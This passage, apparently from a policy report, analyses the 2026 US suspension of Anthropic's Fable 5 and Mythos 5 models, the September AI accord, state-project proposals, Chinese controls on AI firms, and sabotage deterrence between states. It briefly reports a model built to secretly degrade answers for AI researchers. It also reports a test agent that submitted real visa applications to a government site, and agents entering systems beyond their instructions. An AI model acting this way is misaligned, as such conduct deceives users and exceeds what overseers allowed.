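Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic's foreign employees and "certain trusted partners", American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, to use Mythos 5 again. The less restricted model therefore came back first, for users the government trusted, much as American law lets vetted laboratories keep anthrax.

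Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back the next day, after about 18 days offline. In return, Anthropic had promised to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on how it releases these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

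Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it blocks harmless programming requests more often too. The company offered the government early access to its most advanced models, staff to work beside the official testers, and computing power for joint research. The June order had invited companies to do much of this voluntarily. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), another law firm's commentary, notes that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the controls and promised no notice, hearing or appeal if he did.

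No second order was publicly known by early December, though such letters are private and another company may have received one. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave officials the names of the partners that would get it first. Sam Altman said he did not think this was the best process. An administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the government before release. Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

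In November BIS formally repealed a Biden-era rule that had put model weights on the export control list, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The administration had stopped enforcing that rule in 2025. Developers could at least read the rule in advance, but they cannot know when a private letter might come.

### Ball's country without an FDA

Dean Ball published "Leviathan Waking" in Hyperdimensional while the models were still offline. In it, he imagines a country without an FDA, where the government bans a cancer drug that is lethal at slightly above the right dose. The drug's maker had warned of this and had campaigned for years for stricter drug laws, which annoyed officials who boasted that they would never license drugs. When a few patients end up in hospital, the company says that this is common with new drugs and that millions will benefit, and the officials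 are furious. Ball isn't sure whether they mainly want a safer drug or an apology.

He blames both sides. Anthropic was free on paper to release Fable, but he thinks the company was naive to rely on that during its dispute with the Pentagon. He wants Congress to pass a law that binds both the companies and the government and leaves technical judgments to expert bodies, but he doesn't want an FDA for AI.

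Ball illustrates the difference with a smaller dispute from the same month. Anthropic had built Fable to secretly give worse answers to people researching advanced AI models. Nearly everyone on X thought this was unfair, and the company soon backed down. People could judge the fairness of that policy without laboratory tests, but judging how dangerous a bypass is requires testing. White House officials made that judgment in a hurry, about a company they already disliked.

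Ball's parable is a little unfair to Anthropic. The imaginary drug maker skips a voluntary testing scheme, but the American scheme did not yet exist on 9 June, and Anthropic says it spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the government. It is also unfair to the government, because a drug's side effects harm the patients who take it, whereas a hacking tool can hurt people who never chose to use it.

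The comparison with the real FDA is easier to judge:

| | FDA refusal of a new drug | Order of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Written notice and the offer of a hearing | By Anthropic's account, a telephone call a few hours before the letter |
| Reasons | A written explanation of what is wrong with the application | A stated risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, without supporting facts |
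| Standard | A published list of grounds | No published test for AI models |
| Appeal | Senior officials, a hearing, then the courts | A licence application, or a lawsuit on narrow grounds |

The grounds for a lawsuit are narrow because Congress exempted export control decisions from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A plaintiff has to argue, for instance, that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

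The FDA's closest equivalent to the order is the emergency suspension of an approved drug, rather than a refusal, because Fable was already on the market. In 1977 the health secretary suspended phenformin, a diabetes drug that sometimes caused a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. He gave doctors 90 days to move their patients to other treatments, compared with the 90 minutes Anthropic says it was given. A hearing on phenformin followed the suspension.

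### The case for acting first

Officials had reasons to move faster than a drug regulator. Phenformin harmed patients one at a time, and doctors could watch for the symptoms. Someone who found a way past Fable's safeguards could have shared it with thousands of people the same evening, and explaining the danger publicly might have helped others find it. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model, and it admitted that somebody would probably find a much broader bypass eventually. On Friday afternoon, officials could not be sure that Amazon had found the worst of the problem.

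In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, written for Centre Law Group, an export attorney finds a persuasive case for stopping the export first and settling the technical merits later. Anthropic could get its customers back, but nobody could undo a successful attack on a hospital or a power grid. Judge Warren reasoned in much the same way about the hydrogen bomb article in 1979.

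This is a good argument for a pause of several days but a less convincing one for 18, although Anthropic spent some of that time on the new classifier. By the first weekend, outside experts were disputing the danger, and the government could have privately explained its reasoning to Anthropic's engineers or to an independent panel. If weaker models could do the same things, the shutdown also took very little away from attackers.

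The need for speed also does not justify aiming the order at foreigners, since an American criminal could have used the bypass just as easily. Lutnick used export law because it was quick, and export law sorts people by nationality. The order protected the public against American criminals only because Anthropic could not carry it out as written. A law that let officials suspend a model at once, with a hearing soon afterwards, would have been just as fast and better suited to the danger.

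### Costs and leverage

The government controlled access to two models but left Anthropic's ownership, weights and older products alone. The Commerce Department, which mostly deals with trade, treated the models as a security matter and issued the order by private letter. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also joined the calls beforehand and told Amodei he was making a bad decision.

Anthropic lost its best products for about 18 days, and its customers had no warning. For two weeks its foreign researchers could not lawfully use the models either, which probably slowed the work on new safeguards. The threat of another letter is probably the lasting harm.

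Anthropic complied within five hours and had little choice. Amazon, which had reported the bypass, also supplies some of the computers Anthropic depends on. But officials wanted to use Mythos 5 to defend American infrastructure, and Rozenshtein thought a long ban might reduce confidence in the whole American AI industry. Politicians abroad were already losing confidence. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, warned that other countries could shut off infrastructure they controlled, and the British MP Al Carns said hospitals in his country had been using Fable 5 when it was shut off.

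## The 2026 accord and the proposals for a state-run project

The export order of June 2026 stopped two AI models in an afternoon. That summer, AI agents being tested also got into computer systems they had not been told to use. For the industry as a whole, the US government settled for a voluntary accord, which President Trump signed on 29 September with executives from six technology companies. By then, others had proposed far stronger measures, and some wanted the state to develop superintelligence itself.

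### The accord of 29 September

The companies were Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four promises each company made. Each will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and so will an independent outside auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent directors will read the reports and make sure the problems are fixed.

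The accord's outside audit is less strict than the FDA's review of a new drug. The accord does not set up a government auditor or a common method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can apparently choose and pay its own auditor. A drug maker also pays for its own trials, but the FDA can refuse to approve the drug. An AI auditor can only write a critical report to the board, and the company may release the model anyway.

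Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Trump has called it "morally binding" and has ruled out federal regulation of AI, although some executives had recently asked for it, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. On the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord leaves open that it may later "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

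Ordinary law gives the promises some force. The Federal Trade Commission can sue a company that deceives consumers, so advertising an audit that never happened would be risky. A publicly traded company could also have to answer to its shareholders. The Commerce Department still has the export powers it used in June, which might worry a company thinking of leaving the accord.

On 3 December officials met the signatories and set dates for some of the promises, according to a White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company should have formed its internal team, hired its auditor and announced how it will introduce its controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls in place, and it "will aim to" hold a meeting of its board committee. The schedule is quick for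 a first audit, but missing the dates would not break any law.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the Justice Department

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

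The force has 120 days to recommend what the government should do about AI. Stan (2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*) counts them from 15 October, when the members held their first official meeting and adopted a charter. That makes the deadline 12 February 2027. Counting from Trump's announcement would make it 1 February. At the first meeting, the members commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers but did not discuss new laws or rules.

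Clayton has said that "super intelligence is a national security issue" and rejected a pause because other countries would carry on, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. But Clayton, who used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, also compares AI with aviation and the stock market, which the government both promoted and policed. He thinks existing consumer protection and product liability laws can deal with harm from AI.

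His first case came within days. Anthropic had been testing a model by having it fill in a practice copy of a US visa application. When the practice copy did not load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete applications between May and August, as Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode.

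The task force responded that AI companies must disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm. It called this a national security obligation but mentioned no penalties, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. About a week later, the task force was apparently still considering whether to make reporting mandatory. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) quotes Clayton discussing AI agents that hack websites in terms that resemble product liability: "If your product does that, you are responsible".

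Michael is responsible for designing the reporting system, so Anthropic will send reports of its models' misbehavior to an official who in March described the company as an unacceptable threat to national security. Companies will probably be less candid if they expect officials to use their reports against them. In November the force discussed how to let banks, power companies and emergency services report AI attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to UA.News' *Trump group discusses reporting AI-powered cyberattacks*. AI developers might reasonably ask for the same protection.

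Three government agencies, including the National Security Agency, published ten voluntary practices on 16 October for companies that train or test AI agents. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instructions, does something significant that breaches its operator's controls. The definition excludes anything an attacker tricked the agent into doing. The agencies advise companies to assume that agents will often find and exploit gaps in their defences, and to start or resume a training run only when the leadership is satisfied with the precautions.

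This advice resembles the containment rules that the NIH issued for recombinant DNA in 1976. But the NIH could withdraw a laboratory's grant, and the agencies behind the new practices have nothing comparable to withhold from a company that raises its money from investors.

The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force has firmer powers, because it coordinates the people who bring cases. The National Law Review (2026) summarises the memorandum of 13 October that set it up, which the department announced on 5 November. The task force organises criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommends which to pursue first, and will write guidance on how to judge a company's compliance measures. It may ask prosecutors to notify it before they open an investigation or bring charges, though they do not seem to need its approval. It can't create new offences. The memorandum mainly concerns people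 who misuse American AI, so a developer could be a victim or a defendant in the task force's cases.

As of early December, no general federal law required frontier developers to have their models audited or to get permission before releasing them. Older laws on fraud, computer crime and exports still applied to them, as did any government contracts they had signed. The companies got such mild terms partly because the administration wants them to stay ahead of foreign rivals, so it can't easily threaten to stop them all.

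### Plans for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the company dismissed him in the spring of 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay whose chapter "IV. The Project" remains the best-known case for a government project. He predicts that the US government will be "at the helm", that the leading AI companies will merge more or less voluntarily, and that Congress will spend trillions on chips and electricity. He also expects the democracies to form a coalition around the effort.

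He expects growth in computing power and better algorithms to produce AI that can do any mental job by about 2027. Such systems would then do AI research themselves, superintelligence would soon follow, and whoever had it would have an overwhelming military advantage. If all that is true, he thinks, the national security agencies will not leave the work to a start-up, and some form of government project will exist by 2027 or 2028.

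Aschenbrenner also thinks this would be good, because a start-up can't keep its secrets from a hostile intelligence service. He trusts the constitutional chain of command, which has lasted for more than two centuries, over the arrangements that AI companies have invented for themselves, such as the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days. He doesn't think the government needs to own the companies. It could work with them through contracts or a joint venture, much as the Pentagon works with Lockheed Martin, while a few hundred key researchers moved to a secure site.

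Dubach (2026) points out in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a detailed check of the essay's forecasts, that the argument also depends on AI remaining controllable. A government would gain nothing by guarding a system it couldn't direct. Dubach also notes that in that chapter Aschenbrenner calls himself a great believer in the private sector. Aschenbrenner now runs an investment fund that stands to profit before the state steps in.

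In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can match people at any mental task. The commission wanted Congress to offer AI, cloud and data centre companies long contracts, and the Pentagon to give their supplies its highest priority rating. Unlike the wartime project, the plan did not require the state to own anything. Critics complained that the commission had offered hardly any evidence of a Chinese race for AGI.

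*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) examines how a national project could succeed or fail. The consultancy Gladstone AI spent 12 months on the study and interviewed over 100 specialists. It found that the leading companies and their data centres were far too easy for a capable state to penetrate. Many of the interviewees had worked in special forces, intelligence or hacking, which probably helps explain why they saw so many vulnerabilities. A government that took over would inherit the same buildings, the same foreign components and many of the same staff. It would have to vet the staff, replace the components and build some data centres from scratch, and it would need checks on the few officials in charge.

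The research group Convergence Analysis expects a slower process. In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), it argues that the government probably won't take AI companies over, because it can get most of what it wants with smaller measures. Officials could vet researchers, take a seat on a company's board, impose security standards, or restrict who may buy a model. They would add measures as AI became more dangerous.

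Convergence Analysis's account of soft nationalization fits the summer of 2026 fairly well, when Anthropic and OpenAI both gave officials a say in how they released their new models. Nobody in the administration called this a policy of soft nationalization, and most of it was a reaction to specific alarms, but Convergence Analysis had not assumed that officials would follow a plan.

### Shares for the public and public laboratories

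Other proposals are more about who will profit from AI. Trump unexpectedly showed sympathy for Senator Sanders's idea of public ownership, saying on 5 June that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and that a partnership of this kind "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*).

Thubron (2026), in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*, relays a report that officials had talked to AI companies about voluntarily giving the government shares, perhaps to pay a dividend to American households. Altman had raised the idea with Trump in 2025. Anthropic was reportedly not involved in the talks. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, describes an early July report that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 per cent.

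The government set a precedent in 2025 when it converted $11.1 billion of subsidies for the chipmaker Intel into a stake of nearly 10 per cent, without seats on the board. A passive 5 per cent stake in OpenAI would do very little for security, because it would not let officials decide when to release a model. It would be closer to a tax. It might also make the government more lenient, since strict rules would lower the value of its shares, and critics object to the state being both shareholder and regulator. Taking half of each company, as Sanders proposes, could give officials power over releases if the shares carried votes.

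The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders have argued for "public AI", which public bodies would build and run openly to compete with companies' models. The Department of Energy's national laboratories would suit this work well, because they own some of the world's fastest computers and are used to both open and secret research. In November 2025 Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, which set these laboratories to work on AI for science. Dubach notes that the order used the language of the Manhattan Project.

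A public laboratory would take some customers and staff from private developers, but nothing else. It would also give the government its own experts on frontier models, who would not depend on the companies for information. Officials badly lacked such experts when they had to judge Amazon's report on Fable 5. But to match the leading models, the laboratory would have to spend many billions of dollars a year and compete for researchers whom companies pay far more than civil servants earn. A cheaper laboratory could still be useful for testing, but it would not give the state a system to counter a private superintelligence.

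### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed, the government's recent crash programme with biotechnology companies, was very little like the Manhattan Project. It began in May 2020 to produce Covid vaccines and had a budget of about $18 billion by the end of that year. A former drug company executive was its scientific head, and an army general ran the logistics.

The programme backed six vaccines because nobody knew which would work. Moderna received almost $1 billion to develop its vaccine and about $1.5 billion for the first 100 million doses. Pfizer took no American development money because its chief executive wanted to keep officials out of the research. It agreed to sell the government 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, payable only if the FDA authorised the vaccine.

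A vaccine maker normally waits for trial results before building a production line, because most candidates fail. Through its guarantees, the government took over much of that risk, so several companies could make doses while the trials were still running. The companies also benefited from priority orders under the Defense Production Act, which the government extended to Pfizer in December 2020, when Pfizer agreed to sell another 100 million doses. Emergency law protected all the makers from most lawsuits over side effects, somewhat as the Price-Anderson Act had protected the builders of nuclear power stations.

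The government spent a lot of money and received doses, but it gained little control. The companies kept their patents, staff and foreign customers. In 2021 Moderna made about $12 billion in profit, almost all of it from the vaccine. The NIH, whose scientists had worked with Moderna, later disputed with the company who had invented part of the vaccine. Some contracts also weakened the government's usual right to license publicly funded inventions to other manufacturers.

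The FDA also continued to regulate the vaccines. In October 2020 it published a standard that called for about two months of safety data after the last injection, despite objections from the White House. This effectively ruled out a vaccine before the presidential election in November. The agency authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later. Three of the six vaccines had not reached the American public by the end of 2021.

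Operation Warp Speed was an emergency programme that involved the military, but the government did not see Pfizer as a threat and wanted as many doses as the company could make. The commission's plan for AGI is quite similar in relying on contracts and priority orders. It would give Washington less influence, though, because investors already fund frontier AI and the companies hardly need a guaranteed buyer. They have a greater need for electricity and chips, and the government could ask for more in return for those. It would also be harder to tell when an AI programme had succeeded, because the FDA could determine whether a vaccine worked, but no agency has an agreed test for AGI or for whether it is safe to use.

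### What a developer would lose

Few of these plans deal with everything a company might have to give up, so some of the entries below are inferences.

| Plan | Ownership | Control over releases | Choice of staff | Secrecy of methods | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accord of September 2026 | Kept | Kept | Kept | An auditor sees the safety controls | Kept, less the cost of audits |
| Aschenbrenner's project | Perhaps a share in a joint venture | Lost | Lost for the core team | Shared with the state and former rivals | Set by government contracts at first |
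| US–China commission | Kept | Mostly kept, but government orders come first | Kept outside classified work | Depends on the contract | Kept, and probably higher |
| *America's Superintelligence Project* | Left open | Lost | Lost, with strict vetting | Shared with security agencies | Left open |
| Soft nationalization | Kept | Shared with officials | Partly lost through vetting | Officials can inspect | Reduced by delays and lost customers |
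| Small public stake | A few per cent lost | Kept | Kept | Kept | Shared in proportion |
| Public laboratories | Kept | Kept | Kept, with more competition for staff | Kept | Reduced by a public rival |
| Operation Warp Speed | Kept | The FDA decided, as usual | Kept | Mostly kept | Kept, and very large |

Ownership is a poor guide to how much a plan would hurt a developer. Under soft nationalization, a developer would keep full ownership, but officials could delay its best product and keep out its foreign researchers, as happened to Anthropic in June. A company that gave away 5 per cent of its shares would lose some money and otherwise carry on as before. DuPont did not own the plutonium plant it ran at Hanford, but it had more control over the work there than Anthropic had over Fable 5 during those 18 days.

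A developer would also care whether the government imposed controls before buying it. Once its researchers needed security clearances, it could no longer hire freely abroad, and some of its current researchers might leave for a rival, taking its methods with them. The company might then be worth much less by the time the government offered to buy it, which is one reason shareholders might prefer an outright purchase to years of gradual control.

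### The case against a state project

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, thinks state control of AI could be worse than the danger it is meant to prevent. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), he argues that a government determined to stop dangerous AI everywhere would have to watch computers and researchers everywhere. This would give it powers that no free society should want it to have, and would hold back a lot of useful technology. This is a strong objection to a monopoly like the one Congress created for nuclear energy in 1946, but a much weaker one to contracts like those of Operation Warp Speed, which did not stop anyone else from making a vaccine.

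Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book did much to spread the fear of a single all-powerful AI project, has since made a case for keeping development in companies. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he suggests that AGI companies sell shares to investors worldwide and operate under the laws of their home country. Foreign shareholders would gain if the company succeeded, so they would have less reason to fear it than to fear a secret American project. The model also uses existing institutions, which is an advantage if time is short.

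Anthropic took a step in that direction when it listed its shares in November. But a few shares give an investor no real say over a company, and most people in the world can't afford many. The model also doesn't resolve Noah Smith's worry about private power. Bostrom relies on the home government to regulate the company, which works only while the government is stronger than the company.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) examines the effects of merging the leading developers. A single project would have fewer places to secure, but it would attract more determined spies. It might end the race between American companies and intensify the one with China. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a Manhattan Project for AI partly because they expect China to see it as a bid for dominance. Hadshar and Davidson are unsure how these effects would balance out. They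 argue against a merger mainly because it would put so much power in so few hands, with no rival company left to expose abuses or offer the public an alternative.

The Rocky Flats bomb plant and the Soviet Biopreparat programme support them on this last point, since secrecy shielded both from outside critics. A state-run AI project would probably be at least as secret, and its overseers might have to rely on the project's own AI to find out what the project was doing.

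An essay in Lawfare disputes Aschenbrenner's timetable and warns that officials who believe it can justify almost anything. They might nationalize the companies or shut out foreign researchers, and so lose the cooperation needed to make AI safe. This is plausible, since a scientist in a secure facility can't easily ask an outsider to check her work. Aschenbrenner would reply that publishing safety research is of little use if spies can steal the model it was meant for. Which concern should take priority depends a good deal on how near superintelligence is. Open research is worth more than secrecy if superintelligence is twenty years away, but his objection has merit if it is only two years away.

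Private development isn't safe either, because companies also race each other, and a chief executive with a superintelligence would face fewer legal checks than a president. The objections mainly concern merging all development into one project, and a government could take several of the measures in the table without doing that.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast so far

Dubach checked the essay against events up to 21 May 2026. Most of its predictions about technology had held up, including those on electricity shortages and on models that give better answers when they think for longer. Its political predictions had mostly failed, or the opposite had happened. The companies had not merged, Congress had not approved trillions of dollars, and the democracies had not formed a coalition. The administration had loosened export controls on chips.

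Events over the following months fit his forecast better. He had expected the mood in Washington to darken in about 2026 or 2027, and in June the government suspended two American models over a security fear. By October the director of national intelligence was in charge of AI policy. Even the accord partly resembles the "voluntary" agreement he described, since it was reached under the threat of powers the government had already used.

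The United States still has no state-run project. On 3 December officials met the signatories as separate companies, and the deadlines they agreed were for auditors and board meetings. Two weeks earlier, investors had put a record sum into Anthropic, so presumably they either did not expect the government to take over the company soon or expected generous compensation if it did. So far the United States has moved only slightly towards soft nationalization, rather than towards Aschenbrenner's merger.

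His forecast has until 2028 to come true, and one serious attack by an AI system could change the politics within a week. Clayton's recommendations are due in February 2027. If Clayton asks Congress for contracts, clearances and secure data centres, the forecast will look much more plausible.

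## China's control of its own companies, and the threat of sabotage between states

China has not nationalized its leading AI developers either, and it has less reason to. Chinese officials already decide which models the public may use, who may buy the companies and, increasingly, whether their researchers may travel abroad.

### Registration and the party

Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has had to register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The company tests the model and submits the results, and officials then try the model themselves. The technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample. Many of the questions check for content the Communist Party forbids. The agency had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. A company doesn't need to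 register a model it uses only for research or internally.

China's approval process is closer in form to drug law than anything American AI developers face, since a firm needs permission before release and can read the test in advance. But the FDA judges whether a drug is safe and works, while the Chinese test is largely about politics, so a model could pass it and still be very good at hacking. The Chinese agency is also an office of the party's central leadership, so it is not a civilian regulator in the American sense.

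The party also has a presence inside the firms, and company law requires them to accommodate party organisations. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. The US government's much larger stake in Intel came without a board seat. Jason Ross Arnold writes in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that leading Chinese firms have to assist the government at any time. A 2017 law does require organisations to support intelligence work, but outsiders rarely learn what officials ask of AI companies or what the companies manage to refuse.

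### Researchers who need permission to travel

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that some AI founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to go abroad. Its sources were unnamed, and the two companies and the ministry it contacted did not reply to questions, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists and the heads of state firms, but seldom by the staff of private companies. Officials reportedly choose people for their importance to the country as well as their rank. In September Bloomberg reported, again citing unnamed sources, that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips (The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, 2026).

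The legal power to stop people from leaving China is better documented. State Council rules in force since 15 September let officials bar citizens from leaving if they violate the rules on importing and exporting technology, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Suspicion may be enough, as ChinaTechNews' *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) quotes the state newspaper China Daily as saying the bans cover people "suspected of" violations that may threaten industrial or technological security. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told the news agency AFP that outsiders would not know how broadly officials interpret the rules until they applied them to someone.

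The American order of June 2026 barred foreigners from access to two models, whereas these measures stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country. Both treat a researcher's knowledge as something the state may stop at the border. The Chinese measures are far harder on the individual, and they may partly defeat their own purpose, because an ambitious engineer now has a reason to emigrate before becoming important enough for the list.

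### How Beijing undid the sale of Manus

Manus is an AI agent that can screen job applicants, write code and analyse share portfolios. Its maker, Butterfly Effect, started in Beijing in 2022, moved its headquarters to Singapore in mid-2025 and laid off most of its Beijing staff, according to Artvoice's *Manus Was Meta's $2 Billion AI Deal And China Just Killed It* (2026). In December 2025 Meta announced it was buying the company, reportedly for more than $2 billion.

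Several Chinese regulators began to review the deal in January. In March, the authorities stopped two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. On 27 April, the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's economic planning agency, prohibited the foreign investment and told all parties to withdraw. Its one-line statement did not name Meta or explain the decision.

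By then the sale had gone through, and Meta had built the technology into some of its own products. An unnamed person briefed on official thinking told the Financial Times that a completed deal was hard to reverse, so the order was mainly a warning to others and a bargaining chip before a summit with Trump. But by June Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to Lee (2026) in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*. In August Manus said it would become independent again to comply with regulators, and warned that some users might lose their data (ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026).

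Beijing's authority over a company in Singapore is less clear. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* says Chinese law treats technology developed in China by domestic teams as a domestic asset, wherever the company is registered, but it does not identify the law. It also cites a New York Times report that Manus still had development teams in Beijing and Wuhan, which is hard to reconcile with the layoffs. The legal theory may have mattered less than the fact that two founders were in China and could not leave. If the commission used its security review of foreign investment, its decision could not be appealed, because Chinese law makes such decisions final.

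The United States also undoes completed purchases on security grounds, sometimes in medicine. In 2019 it made the Chinese company iCarbonX give up its majority stake in PatientsLikeMe, an American website where patients share medical information. Beijing's order was unusual because Butterfly Effect had tried to stop being a Chinese company. IBTimes UK also relays a report that American investors now need approval before they fund ByteDance or the other AI developers Moonshot AI and StepFun.

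### Biotechnology under the same government

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice and fined him three million yuan, then about $430,000. The court found that he and two colleagues had no licence to practise medicine and had forged ethics documents.

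China had no criminal law written for one of the most notorious experiments in modern biology, so the court treated it much like unlicensed surgery. In 2021 China made implanting a gene-edited embryo a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison, and listed it among offences against public health.

China's Biosecurity Law, which took effect in April 2021, declares biosecurity an important part of national security and puts the party's national security leadership in charge of policy. Only organisations established in China may do research that officials class as medium or high risk, and they must register it or get approval. The law also asserts state sovereignty over human genetic resources, meaning both samples, such as blood, and the data scientists derive from them. Foreign organisations may not collect or store these in China, and sending them abroad requires official permission.

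Chinese officials had enforced earlier versions of the genetic rules against two companies that later came under scrutiny in Washington. In 2018 the science ministry published its penalties against a subsidiary of WuXi AppTec, which had shipped 5,165 samples of human serum abroad labelled as dog plasma, and against BGI, which had sent genetic data abroad without permission during a project with Oxford University. The two governments' policies on genetic data have since become fairly similar. In 2025 the US Justice Department began restricting bulk transfers of Americans' genetic data to China.

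The contrast between AI and biotechnology is weaker in China than in the United States. Chinese law treats all biosecurity as a matter of national security, while American law does so only for parts of it. Chinese AI developers also face a routine registration requirement that American developers don't. But some of the contrast remains. AstraZeneca bought Gracell, a Chinese maker of cell therapies, for up to $1.2 billion in 2024, and the German firm BioNTech bought the Chinese biotechnology company Biotheus in 2025. The Chinese government let both sales stand. It evidently considered losing a maker of AI agents more dangerous than losing a maker of cancer treatments.

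China controls AI developers' public services, their foreign ownership and the movements of some of their people, but it has no known rule requiring permission to train a powerful model. The internet regulator, the planning commission and the border authorities each handle some of these controls under the party's direction. The procedure for registering a chatbot is published and fairly predictable, but officials gave no reasons for blocking the $2 billion sale of Manus, and the list of people who can't freely leave the country, which includes some researchers, is secret. Once a founder is inside the country, the state has nearly all the leverage. The companies' main source of leverage is that Beijing wants them to catch up with American developers, which can't happen if it frightens away the people it needs.

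### Mutual assured AI malfunction

China's travel rules are meant to stop rivals from acquiring its AI, but a rival might prefer to stop anyone from having it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if one state seemed close to superintelligence, others would sabotage its project. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

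Other states would fear a superintelligence project because its owner might be able to disarm them if it succeeded, and the system might harm everyone if its creators lost control of it. Promises would do little to ease these fears. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) remark that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. Even allies would worry about a loss of control.

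A state that wanted to interfere could start with spying, then secretly tamper with a model's training, attack the data centres with malicious software and, if none of that worked, bomb them. The most extreme step would be to threaten targets unrelated to AI. Escalating in stages gives the other government chances to stop. The hope is that each government will expect such a response and never begin the riskiest kind of project. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI repeatedly improves itself without human help.

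Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says such a regime may arise by default, without a treaty, because governments would hold back their own developers to avoid provoking an attack.

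### What a rival could see

Arnold doubts that governments could tell when to act. Satellites can find data centres, and spies can count chips, but a new algorithm leaves no such trace. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than its American competitors, and senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Arnold fears that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack it needlessly, or might miss a real breakthrough. More spying wouldn't fully solve this, because information that shows how far a rival has got may also help the spy's own country catch up.

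DeepSeek is better evidence that a follower can escape notice than that a leader can, because R1 roughly matched what American companies had already done. A project trying to get far ahead of everyone might still need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide.

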